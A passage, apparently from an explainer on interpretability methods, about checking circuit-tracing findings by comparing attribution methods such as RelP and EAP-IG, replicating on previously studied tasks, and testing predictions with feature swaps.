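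Finally, a second dictionary or attribution method can show whether the result comes from the tool. When Li and Subramani required components to appear in every per-prompt circuit, the average overlap between different tasks fell to nearly zero with RelP but was still at least 0.36 with EAP-IG, so the overlap depended heavily on the method. Researchers can also try a method on a task already studied by other means. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* does this with a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had partly worked out, completing a range of years with a later year.

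Different circuits can support the same task, so the two methods may select different units, but their results should lead to the same predictions about the model's behavior. If both have found the step where the model represents the state, swapping Texas for California should make the model answer "Sacramento" with either set of features. Neither swap should change the answer to a question that doesn't depend on the state.
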